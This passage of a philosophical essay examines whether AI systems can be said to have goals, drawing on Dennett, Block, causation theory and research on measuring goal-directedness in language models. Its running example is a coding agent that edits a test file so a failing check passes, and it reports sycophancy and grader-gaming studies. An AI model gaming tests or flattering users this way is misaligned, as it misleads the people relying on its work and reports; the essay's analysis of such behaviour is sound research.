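Counting the length of the goal's description stops people from cheating. In a footnote, Dennett considers describing each picture by giving it a name. The name "F" is short, but a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names up to 900 bits long. Similarly, "it wanted to do exactly what it did" fits all 1,000 choices but doesn't shorten the description, because a reader would need the whole list of choices to know what the goal was.

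Because stating a goal takes bits, a goal that predicts choices only weakly also needs a long record before it saves more bits than it uses. Over 1,000 choices, a goal that predicted 60% of them correctly would save 29 bits, far fewer than the 144 needed to state it. It would have to predict about 72% correctly to save 144. Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on the same basic idea, that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it improves predictions.

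A saving of 570 bits is too large to be due to chance, so the goal captures a real pattern in the choices. But another description might capture the same pattern. If the test file was open on every occasion, "edits the test file when a check fails" might fit as many choices, and it would be odd to decide between a want and a habit by comparing the lengths of their descriptions.

The saving also doesn't show that the goal is a cause. Someone with 1,000 days of barometer readings can shorten the record of storms in the same way, although barometers don't cause storms. Knowing the readings shortens the record of storms by exactly as many bits as knowing the storms shortens the record of readings, whereas causation normally runs in only one direction.

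Dennett wouldn't accept that wants might be real patterns that cause nothing. He says in a footnote that anyone who finds the kind of predictive pattern he has in mind has found a causal power, a difference in the world that makes a later difference and can be tested by varying things. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour matters less than changing what passers-by take it to mean. He is surely right about the sign, but the reason to believe him is what happens when someone changes it. A barometer also predicts the weather, yet tampering with it doesn't change the weather. The 570 bits can help us choose what to vary, but someone still has to vary it to find out whether it is a cause.

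Even a goal that passes such tests needn't have a counterpart inside the agent. In 1981 Dennett separated two claims that he thought people confused: that there is a real pattern in what people do, and that a roughly similar pattern in their brains produces it. He thought the first was beyond reasonable doubt and the second was a good hypothesis to investigate. *Real Patterns* illustrates the difference with another set of pictures. The program scattered dots thickly around five centres and thinly between them. It then repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step drew a bar. Many small habits could similarly add up to choices that look like an attempt to make a test pass.

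In an example of Dennett's, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Each treats as noise some of what the other treats as pattern, and each predicts her well over the years, though they sometimes disagree about major decisions. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, though not everyone who likes the intentional stance agrees. If he is right, some questions about motive have no answer, perhaps including parts of the 2026 dispute over why OpenAI's agents misbehaved in tests. That would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks that an attribution of belief or motive names one particular inner cause.

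### What does a chatbot want?

Unlike a chess program, a chatbot has no obvious goal. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) contrasts deep theories of mind, on which beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, with shallow ones like Dennett's, on which having beliefs and desires depends on how the whole system is disposed to respond. He adopts a shallow theory to be as generous to the models as he can, since it makes it easier for a machine to count as having beliefs and desires.

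He then asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac. It told him that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author had married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that the way to predict all these answers is to credit the model with a belief about where Balzac married. (On another trial it said Paris.)

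But people don't speak because of their beliefs alone. They also want to inform, warn or persuade. Frankish sees no reason to attribute such desires to a language model, because it has no needs that informing anybody would satisfy. Yet without a desire to communicate, it is hard to see why the model would say anything, and the predictions depended on treating it as a speaker. So it seems implausible either to grant the model communicative desires or to deny them.

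To solve this problem, Frankish compares the chatbot with a chess computer, which doesn't play for fun or to pass the time. The simplest desire that explains its moves is to play chess. He proposes that a chatbot likewise has a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and must reply cooperatively. The rules are roughly those that the philosopher Paul Grice found in human conversation, which require speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Frankish concludes that chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

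Frankish anticipates the reply that people might also be playing the chat game. He answers that what people say is connected with much else that they do, and that making sense of all of it takes many more desires. This suggests that his conclusion won't hold for every system built on a language model. A coding agent opens files, runs tests and changes things, and attributing a desire to chat to it does little to predict which file it will edit.

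Sycophancy fits poorly with Frankish's chat-game interpretation, even when a model only talks. A sycophantic model tends to agree with the user's opinions whether or not they are true. Since the game requires truthful replies, the interpretation has to treat agreement with a false opinion as a bad move, much as Jones attributes some of Ella's choices to noise. Someone who says that the model wants to please the user can predict which way the errors will go.

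This explanation is useful during a conversation, because a user who thinks the model wants to please him will ask for its view before giving his own. From the design stance, the explanation is that training favoured agreement, because raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them. That is more useful to a developer, because it suggests changing how the raters score answers. Both explanations can be true, since the first is about what the model is doing now and the second is about how it came to be as it is.

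Explaining a model's agreement by a desire to please and explaining it by a trained habit could still lead to different predictions. Suppose a user says he would be delighted if someone proved him wrong. A model that wants to please him should look for mistakes, while a model that has merely learned in training to repeat opinions should keep agreeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The test is only suggestive, since a dog or a model could also learn a more elaborate habit that takes the listener's mood into account.

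Predicting a model from its beliefs and wants is harder than predicting a person or an animal that way, because a prompt can change what the model seems to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that when Google's Gemini was told it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. It stopped only when given convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's training. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and in a set of role-playing prompts from a test of honesty, it almost always went back to being Gemini when told that it could stop. The paper's explanation is that the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, so "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie. Whether or not that is right, what a model says in one conversation is an unreliable guide to what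 it believes in the next.

An interpreter can respond by attributing beliefs and wants to a single conversation rather than to the model, a possibility Frankish mentions in a footnote. Each attribution is then more accurate, but the interpreter may have to state more goals. If the 1,000 choices in the calculation came from ten conversations, and the agent had a different goal in each, stating ten goals at 144 bits each would take 1,440 bits, more than listing the choices outright. Five goals would be enough to use up the whole saving.

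### The machine that looks everything up

So far the evidence for a want has been behaviour, including what a system would do in circumstances that haven't come up yet. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no amount of such evidence could establish that a system is intelligent, because that depends on the processing that produces the behaviour. On this view, which he called psychologism, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do even though only one of them was intelligent.

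Block's argument begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking up key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Block therefore replaced the judge with a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

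He then described a machine that meets this standard for a conversation of limited length. People can type only finitely many things in an hour, so programmers could in principle write down and store every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but it only looks them up, so any intelligence the conversation shows is the programmers'.

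A coding agent could work in the same way. Its table would contain a step towards a passing test for every state of the project and every instruction it might receive. If someone locked the test file, the agent would take another route. Assuming that it aimed at a pass would save as many bits in predicting its behaviour as it would for an agent that really had that aim, although nothing in the agent represented the test passing.

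Block claims only that some mechanisms, such as looking everything up, rule out intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and who then turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent.

An interpretationist can accept that the table wants the test to pass, however odd that sounds, because on this view wanting something is a matter of being predictable in a certain way. The other reply is that the table couldn't exist. If a user can make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the conversation can go in 10⁶⁰ ways, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Dennett discussed this kind of explosion, though not in reply to Block. He noted that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply the internal complexity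 it needs, and that the brain, which is finite and quick, must have some compact way of representing things. Versatile behaviour in a system of ordinary size is therefore good evidence that it isn't a table.

The second reply is better in practice, but it concedes Block's point. It treats behaviour as evidence about a system's internal workings, and that evidence can mislead. A language model is certainly too small to be Block's table. That doesn't show it has goals, because a compact system might consist of many habits that together look like one aim, like the dots that turned into bars.

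### Explaining without pushing

Suppose that the pattern is real and that the system is not a lookup table. It may still seem that the want causes nothing. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Somebody could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells, and an observer who recognised it could predict its moves by thinking about chess instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. But the rule would still determine the state of every cell, and no cell would come on because the program wants checkmate.

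The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way the want could still explain something. In *Program Explanation*, first published in 1990, they argue that a property can be causally relevant to an effect without producing it. They give the example of a closed glass flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules strike the glass hard enough to break it. The temperature doesn't strike the glass, but it explains the crack, because water that hot was practically bound to contain some molecules that would break the flask. If those particular molecules had been elsewhere, others would have cracked it. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the crack.

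The chess program's aim might program for its moves in the same sense. If the cells are arranged so that they amount to a program that aims at checkmate, some of them will come on and spell out a good move, whatever the exact arrangement. Similarly, the order placed by Dennett's stockbroker would have had the same effect whichever finger he had used to dial. A believer in the exclusion argument will object that we learn from the temperature only that there were suitable molecules, and that this doesn't make the temperature a cause.

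The proposal also covers properties other than wants. Block's programmers filled their table with steps that lead to a pass, which ensures that some entry or other will produce one. This property of the table explains the edits as well as the temperature explains the crack, though the system looks up its answers and represents no goal. To show that a want programs for the coding agent's edits, a researcher would have to find the state that represents a pass, hold it fixed while varying the rest of the computation, and see whether the agent still heads for a pass. The researcher would then have to remove the state and see whether the agent stops doing so.

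## Agents in small simulated worlds: what would change if the consequences changed

To say that the coding agent edited the test because it wanted the test to pass seems to imply that it would have left the file alone if it had not wanted that. Hume's restatement of his first definition of cause has the same form, and David Lewis built a theory of causation on statements of this kind in "Causation" (1973).

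### The backup cause

On Lewis's theory, an event *e* depends causally on a separate event *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*, and *c* is a cause of *e* if a chain of such dependences runs from *c* to *e*. To work out what would have happened without *c*, Lewis considers a course of events that lacks *c* but otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. This usually means keeping the past the same until just before *c*, leaving *c* out, and following what would happen next under the laws of nature.

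The barometer is no longer a problem, because if the needle had stuck, the air pressure would have been just as low and the storm would still have come.

The standard difficulty for the theory is pre-emption, where a backup cause would produce the effect if the actual cause failed. Suppose mains electricity lights a hospital lamp, and a generator will start within seconds if the mains fail. The mains supply lights the lamp at nine, but the lamp would still have been lit at nine if the supply had failed a minute earlier. Lewis handled such cases with chains of dependence. The light at nine depends on the mains current in the lamp's wire an instant before, since the generator could not have started in that instant, and that current depends on the supply a minute earlier.

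Chains of dependence don't help if the backup is already under way. Ann and Ben both throw stones at a bottle, and Ann's stone gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, but at every point in her stone's flight, the bottle would have broken without it because Ben's stone was right behind. In 2000 Lewis revised his theory, partly because of cases like this. He now also asked whether changing when or how one event happened would change when or how the other did. If Ann had thrown a little earlier, the bottle would have broken a little earlier, but a similar change to Ben's throw would have made no difference.

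A coding agent could contain the same arrangement. Suppose it wants the test to pass and also has a trained habit of editing test files, and in one run the want leads to the edit just before the habit would have. The agent would have made the edit without the want, yet the want caused it. So if a researcher removes a want and the behaviour doesn't change, the want may still have caused the behaviour when it was present.

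### Changing what an action leads to

It is hard to say what the coding agent would do without its want, because nobody knows which parts of the network to leave out. The consequences of its actions are much easier to change, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price and it knew this. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

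The main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right.

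If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the floor is so icy that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time, because choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right. If both things change at once, it should go right again. A mouse with a habit of going right would make none of these adjustments, and a mouse with a habit of heading towards the cheese would adjust to the cheese but not to the ice.

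Kenton and colleagues represent this world as a graph, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. For each of these three variables they add another, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on those before it. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

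An experimenter can intervene at either level. She can pick the mouse up in a single trial and put it in the left square, which changes its position but not its policy, because the mouse couldn't have anticipated the move. If she changes the ice for hundreds of trials in a row, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse has time to learn about it. To find the arrows between mechanisms, she holds every other variable fixed, changes one mechanism, and checks whether another responds. For the mouse, arrows run from the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese to the policy.

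No later event causes an earlier one here, although these arrows seem to run backwards in time because the mouse chooses before it slips or eats. The usual place of the cheese is a standing fact that the mouse has learned from previous trials.

The procedure also separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. The graph includes no further effects of getting the cheese, so Kenton and colleagues label getting it as what the mouse optimises. An engineer could test the coding agent the same way by making the user's approval independent of the test result and telling the agent so. If the agent still worked for a pass, that would suggest it didn't want the pass only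 for approval.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. They also prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph, but the proof assumes, among other things, that agents choose the best available policy under every intervention. Real mice and language models don't do this.

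The idea can still reveal influence that nobody intended. In 2021 Tom Everitt and other researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-wrote, later pointed out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommended content, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different recommender. By the paper's criterion, the recommender's influence on opinions may therefore be goal-directed and not a side effect.

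### Two devices with the same record

Imagine a laboratory tests two devices, one red and one blue, in a version of the mouse's world without ice. The cheese is on the right for the first 100 trials, and both devices go right every time. The laboratory then moves the cheese to the left and gives each device 500 practice trials. In the next 100 trials, the red device goes left 96 times, and the blue one still goes right every time.

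The first 100 trials don't distinguish the devices, because "it goes right" and "it goes where the cheese is" both fit each record perfectly. Anyone who said before the move that the red device was going right to get the cheese implied something that its record didn't settle, and the later trials confirmed it. The statement therefore had causal content by the standard applied to the coding agent. The same statement about the blue device fit its first 100 trials just as well but was probably false.

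The claim was only probably false because a backup cause can mislead the laboratory too. The blue device may have steered by the cheese in the first 100 trials but also contain a spring that pushes it to the right whenever it tries to turn left. In those trials the steering alone determined where the device went, and the spring stayed slack. After the cheese is moved, the spring overrides the steering, and the device behaves as if the cheese had never mattered. The laboratory would have to open the device to find out whether it contains such a spring.

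The red device's success also leaves open what it seeks and how it chooses its moves. It may be seeking the smell of the cheese, which the laboratory moved along with the cheese. Or it may simply repeat whichever move has recently led to food. After 500 practice trials, a device following that rule would go left without representing the cheese or the effects of its moves. It would still be an agent on the definition given by Kenton and colleagues, which requires only that its policy would change if the consequences of its actions changed. A quicker test would be to show the device the cheese in its new place and give it no practice.

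### Whose adapting is it?

Suppose a training program adjusted the red device's weights after every move in the 500 practice trials, and the weights don't change at any other time. The device can then adapt only during training. If the laboratory moves the cheese back to the right, the device will keep going left until somebody trains it again.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this problem with a thermostat. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent on their definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) is generally not an agent once training has ended, although the training process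 is. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

On this view, "the red device wants cheese" is mainly true of the device combined with its training. It is like saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes, with training in place of natural selection.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a machine can be interpreted as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world. Under such an interpretation, the machine's internal states are beliefs that change with each new input exactly as the rules of probability require, and the machine always takes the best action given those beliefs and some goal. A machine that can be interpreted this way is an agent under that interpretation, regardless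 of how it was made.

Biehl and Virgo don't require the beliefs to be true. The blue device could therefore count as an agent that is certain the cheese is on the right and treats everything it sees as irrelevant. That makes it too easy to count as an agent, much as Dennett's lectern would count as one if we could attribute any belief to it. Biehl and Virgo also say that the goal is part of the interpretation and needn't correspond to anything physical in the machine.

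Whether an adaptation belongs to a system or to its training seems to depend on how the system finds out that the consequences have changed. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but it responds to what it reads. When Ozer and Nti told their coding agents that leaving a contradictory test to fail was an acceptable outcome, the agents stopped cheating without any retraining. Training had given them the capacity to respond this way, but the response was their own. The red device in the example lacks that capacity and would keep going left even if someone told it about the move.

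The copies of o3 that Højmark and colleagues trained on invented documents are harder to classify. Their weights changed, so they adapted partly during training. But the documents described what the grader rewarded, and the models still had to apply that information to a task about keeping a promise.

### A score for goal-directedness

The definition in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from Dennett's intentional stance.

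The analyst begins with a hypothesis about the goal, in the form of a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A system that aims at U may be more or less good at it. So for each average utility that a system could achieve, the analyst takes the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These policies form a family, ranging from incompetent to perfect. The score is the extent to which the best-fitting member of the family predicts the system's choices better than blind guessing does:

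MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, π′ ranges over the family, and the sum runs over every decision D. Pa_D is the information available at that decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In the example that MacDermott and colleagues give, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and a mouse that can tell where it is goes towards it 80% of the time. With two options, the policies in the family go towards the cheese with probability

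e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the policy favours the cheese. At β = ln 2 this is 80%, so that policy fits the mouse best. On average it gives the mouse's choices a log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, β is ln 3 and the score is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

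A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options.

This is the saving per choice from the calculation about 1,000 choices, leaving out what it takes to state the goal. MacDermott and colleagues guard against made-up goals differently, by letting the analyst measure goal-directedness only towards things other than the system's own actions. Otherwise any system that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the top score for wanting to do exactly what it did. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore be uninformative.

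The formula gives odd results for the two devices. Over the first 100 trials, both score 1 bit for aiming at the cheese. Over the 100 trials after the move, the red device scores 0.76 bits, while the blue device still scores 1 bit even though it never reaches the cheese. This happens because the family includes policies with a negative β, which avoid the cheese, and one of these predicts the blue device perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a system which does as badly as possible scores as high as one which does as well as possible, and they suggest giving the worst system's score a minus sign.

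Pooling all 200 trials gives a more sensible answer. The red device goes towards the cheese in 196 of them and scores 0.86 bits. The blue device goes towards it in exactly half, so no value of β predicts it better than guessing, and it scores 0. So the score depends heavily on which circumstances the sample includes. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest calculating the score on data from interventions, such as the data the laboratory collected by moving the cheese.

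A high score is also weaker evidence when the goal is easy to reach. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored a total of 37.8 over many decisions. When the goal covered two, three or four squares, the best policies scored between 16.8 and 21.4, because many more policies would have succeeded.

The score also doesn't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it is at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. If the coding agent can win approval only by passing the test, it will score at least as high for aiming to pass as for aiming at approval, even if approval is its only goal. An engineer can learn more by breaking the link between passing and approval.

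### Do language models use what they have?

A clumsy system that does its best gets a low MEG score, as does a skilled system that barely tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

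GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

where achievable performance is what the model would manage if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skills would allow 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm, then GD is 2/3.

The researchers set four tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall:

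- Build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%.
- Given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Work out such a division and also build it, while the program sometimes replaces an action with a random one or inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
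- Do all of this without knowing the heights.

They estimated achievable performance by testing each model on the separate skills, such as estimating the height of one block, and simulating the result of combining them.

Most of the eight Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of what their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score may reflect something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to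 "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell short of what its abilities allowed.

The results support the counterfactual that the same model would have measured more carefully if measuring had been its only job. They don't show that it measured less carefully because it only weakly wanted the tall tower. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could give a model a competing goal or merely a habit of moving on. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model made just as little effort on the small tasks, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and its score would come out too high.

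Developers have since released much stronger models, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. In 2026, most of Ozer and Nti's agents had nearly the opposite fault, violating the specification to get a passing test.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which makes good decisions under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, meaning a description of what affects what and how strongly. If the agent always decides perfectly, the model is exact. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the few exceptions are finely balanced ones.

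For example, suppose a mouse chooses between two boxes and eats any cheese it finds. The cheese is in the right-hand box with probability *q*, which the mouse has learned but the experimenter doesn't know. She teaches the mouse a signal meaning that, with probability *r*, she has put the cheese in the left-hand box, wherever it was before. A mouse that always picks the box more likely to hold the cheese takes the right-hand one as long as (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than ½. She can therefore work out *q* without looking in the boxes, by raising *r* until the mouse switches. If it switches at *r* = 0.375, then *q* = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

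The proof by Richens and Everitt extends this method to many variables. It finds the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches, and uses them to calculate the probabilities and the causal arrows, including arrows between hidden variables. An agent that falls slightly short of the best decisions will switch a little too early or too late. The errors this causes in the model grow in proportion to the shortfall while it is small, and the model may miss the weakest causal links.

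The theorem has strict conditions. The agent must cope with every change of a certain basic kind to any of the relevant variables, knowing what has changed but without practising in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases but has side effects, and who must judge their risks without experimenting on them. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't alter the parts of the environment that the payoff depends on. This excludes the mouse on the ice, whose choice changes its position, though Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended.

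Formally, saying that an agent "must have learned a causal model" means that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so someone who knew the policy could answer any question that could be answered using the model. It does not follow that the model is in any particular place in the agent, or that any separate part of the agent corresponds to it. The mouse with the boxes might store only its switching point, 0.375, and never represent the number 0.8.

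Still, the theorem raises a difficulty for Block's lookup table. Since *r* can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite table can list the right choice for each value. A table could list the switching point instead, but it would then be a compact summary of the environment rather than a list of answers somebody wrote in advance.

The theorem is much more about what an agent knows than what it wants. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function and keep it fixed. They also show that someone with a causal model can work out good decisions for any goal that depends on the model's variables. An agent that knows exactly what its actions lead to could use this knowledge to get the cheese or to avoid it.

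### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They hold that a score like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, no way of moving is better than any other, and a mouse that looks for cheese can't be told apart from one that wanders at random. The same is true if a black hole lies in every direction. The MEG formula gives 0 in both cases, because all policies do equally well and assuming that the mouse has a goal predicts its moves no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in the empty grid, so every way of moving is equally goal-directed. That seems harmless, because an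 experimenter can add cheese to find out whether the mouse wants it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about precision is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, want to eat it now or to keep it, or want only to stop being hungry. No matter how many of these an experimenter rules out, she can always describe two more goals that predict the same behaviour in every test so far. They conclude that what counts as wanting cheese is open to negotiation.

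They are right that no finite set of tests picks out one exact goal. The same is true of people, who often couldn't say whether they would still want a dinner out if the restaurant changed its menu. But the lack of an exact answer doesn't make every answer equally good. However finely anyone describes cheese, its location affected the red device and had no effect on the blue one that the laboratory could detect. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that an observer chooses which variables to examine, but that choice doesn't determine what the devices do when those variables change.

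Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real agents deal with other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon calculate MEG for agents in groups, though MEG could be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

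They are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a system. Very different mechanisms can underlie pursuit of the same goal, and a mouse may pursue cheese while representing only something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This program did no better than chance.

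The experiment is weak evidence about goals. A network that sorts points into two groups isn't steering towards an outcome, so it is unclear that it has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also looked only at weights, whereas a goal might show up in a network's activations. They admit that the limits of their detecting program could explain the result.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracked how far a mouse had got through a task. They infer that an animal can reach a goal reliably without representing the goal itself. If so, a researcher who searched the red device for a state that stands for cheese might find nothing, even though the device goes wherever the cheese is.

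Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting agents in realistic simulations instead of scoring them, and observing how their behaviour develops under varying constraints without assuming that they have mental states. The laboratory did something close to this when it moved the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear. For the two devices, the main assumptions are that the place of the cheese was the right thing to vary and that 500 practice trials were enough.

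## A language model that picks its rhyme in advance: changing an inner state and watching the outcome

The laboratory could move the cheese, but it couldn't directly change the red device's goal. Researchers can try something close to that with a language model. Whether their experiments show that an inner state causes what the model writes depends on how they change the state, and the interventionist account of causation sets the conditions that change must meet.

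### What counts as an intervention

The account belongs to a family of theories that regard causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008). In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed a version that explains causation in terms of what a free agent can bring about. According to the encyclopedia, free action is an inadequate basis for such a theory. A doctor who freely gives a patient a pill may cure him by reassuring him, even if the drug does nothing. Menzies and Price's theory would also be a poor guide to whether anyone's will causes anything, since it already relies on the idea of acting at will.

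In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward replaced the free action with an intervention, which a person, a random-number generator or the weather could carry out. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. Something that changes X is an intervention on X with respect to Y if

1. it overrides whatever usually determines X, so that X depends on it alone,
2. it affects Y only by way of X, if it affects Y at all, and
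3. it isn't correlated with other causes of Y that bypass X.

X causes Y, in given circumstances, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y.

Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger is an intervention on the needle. Lowering the air pressure over the district would also move the needle, but it breaks condition 2 because it can cause a storm independently of the needle. Pushing the needle only on days with a bad forecast breaks condition 3.

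This definition uses causal words, so someone with no idea of causation couldn't learn from it what causation is. Woodward accepts that. The definition is still useful, because we can know that fingers move needles before we know whether needles cause storms. A follower of Hume can use it too.

John Campbell argued in "An Interventionist Approach to Causation in Psychology" (2007) that the interventionist account suits psychological causes. On this account, wanting to wave causes your arm to go up if changing the want would change the chance that the arm goes up. This requires neither a strict law connecting the two nor a known mechanism.

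In practice, we can usually change what the woman at the party wants only by telling her something. If we tell her that her friend is angry with her, we also change her mood and her beliefs, and these may keep her arm down whatever she wants. But a researcher can set a language model's activations directly.

### A couplet with its ending chosen early

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

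The model might have written a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" before it began and written the line to end there. The couplet would look the same in both cases. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, the researchers had guessed that the model was writing word by word without much forethought.

To find out, they trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a word or a sound, and the researchers label it by reading the texts in which it is active. They then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At that point, features for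 the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which made those words more likely at the end of the second line.

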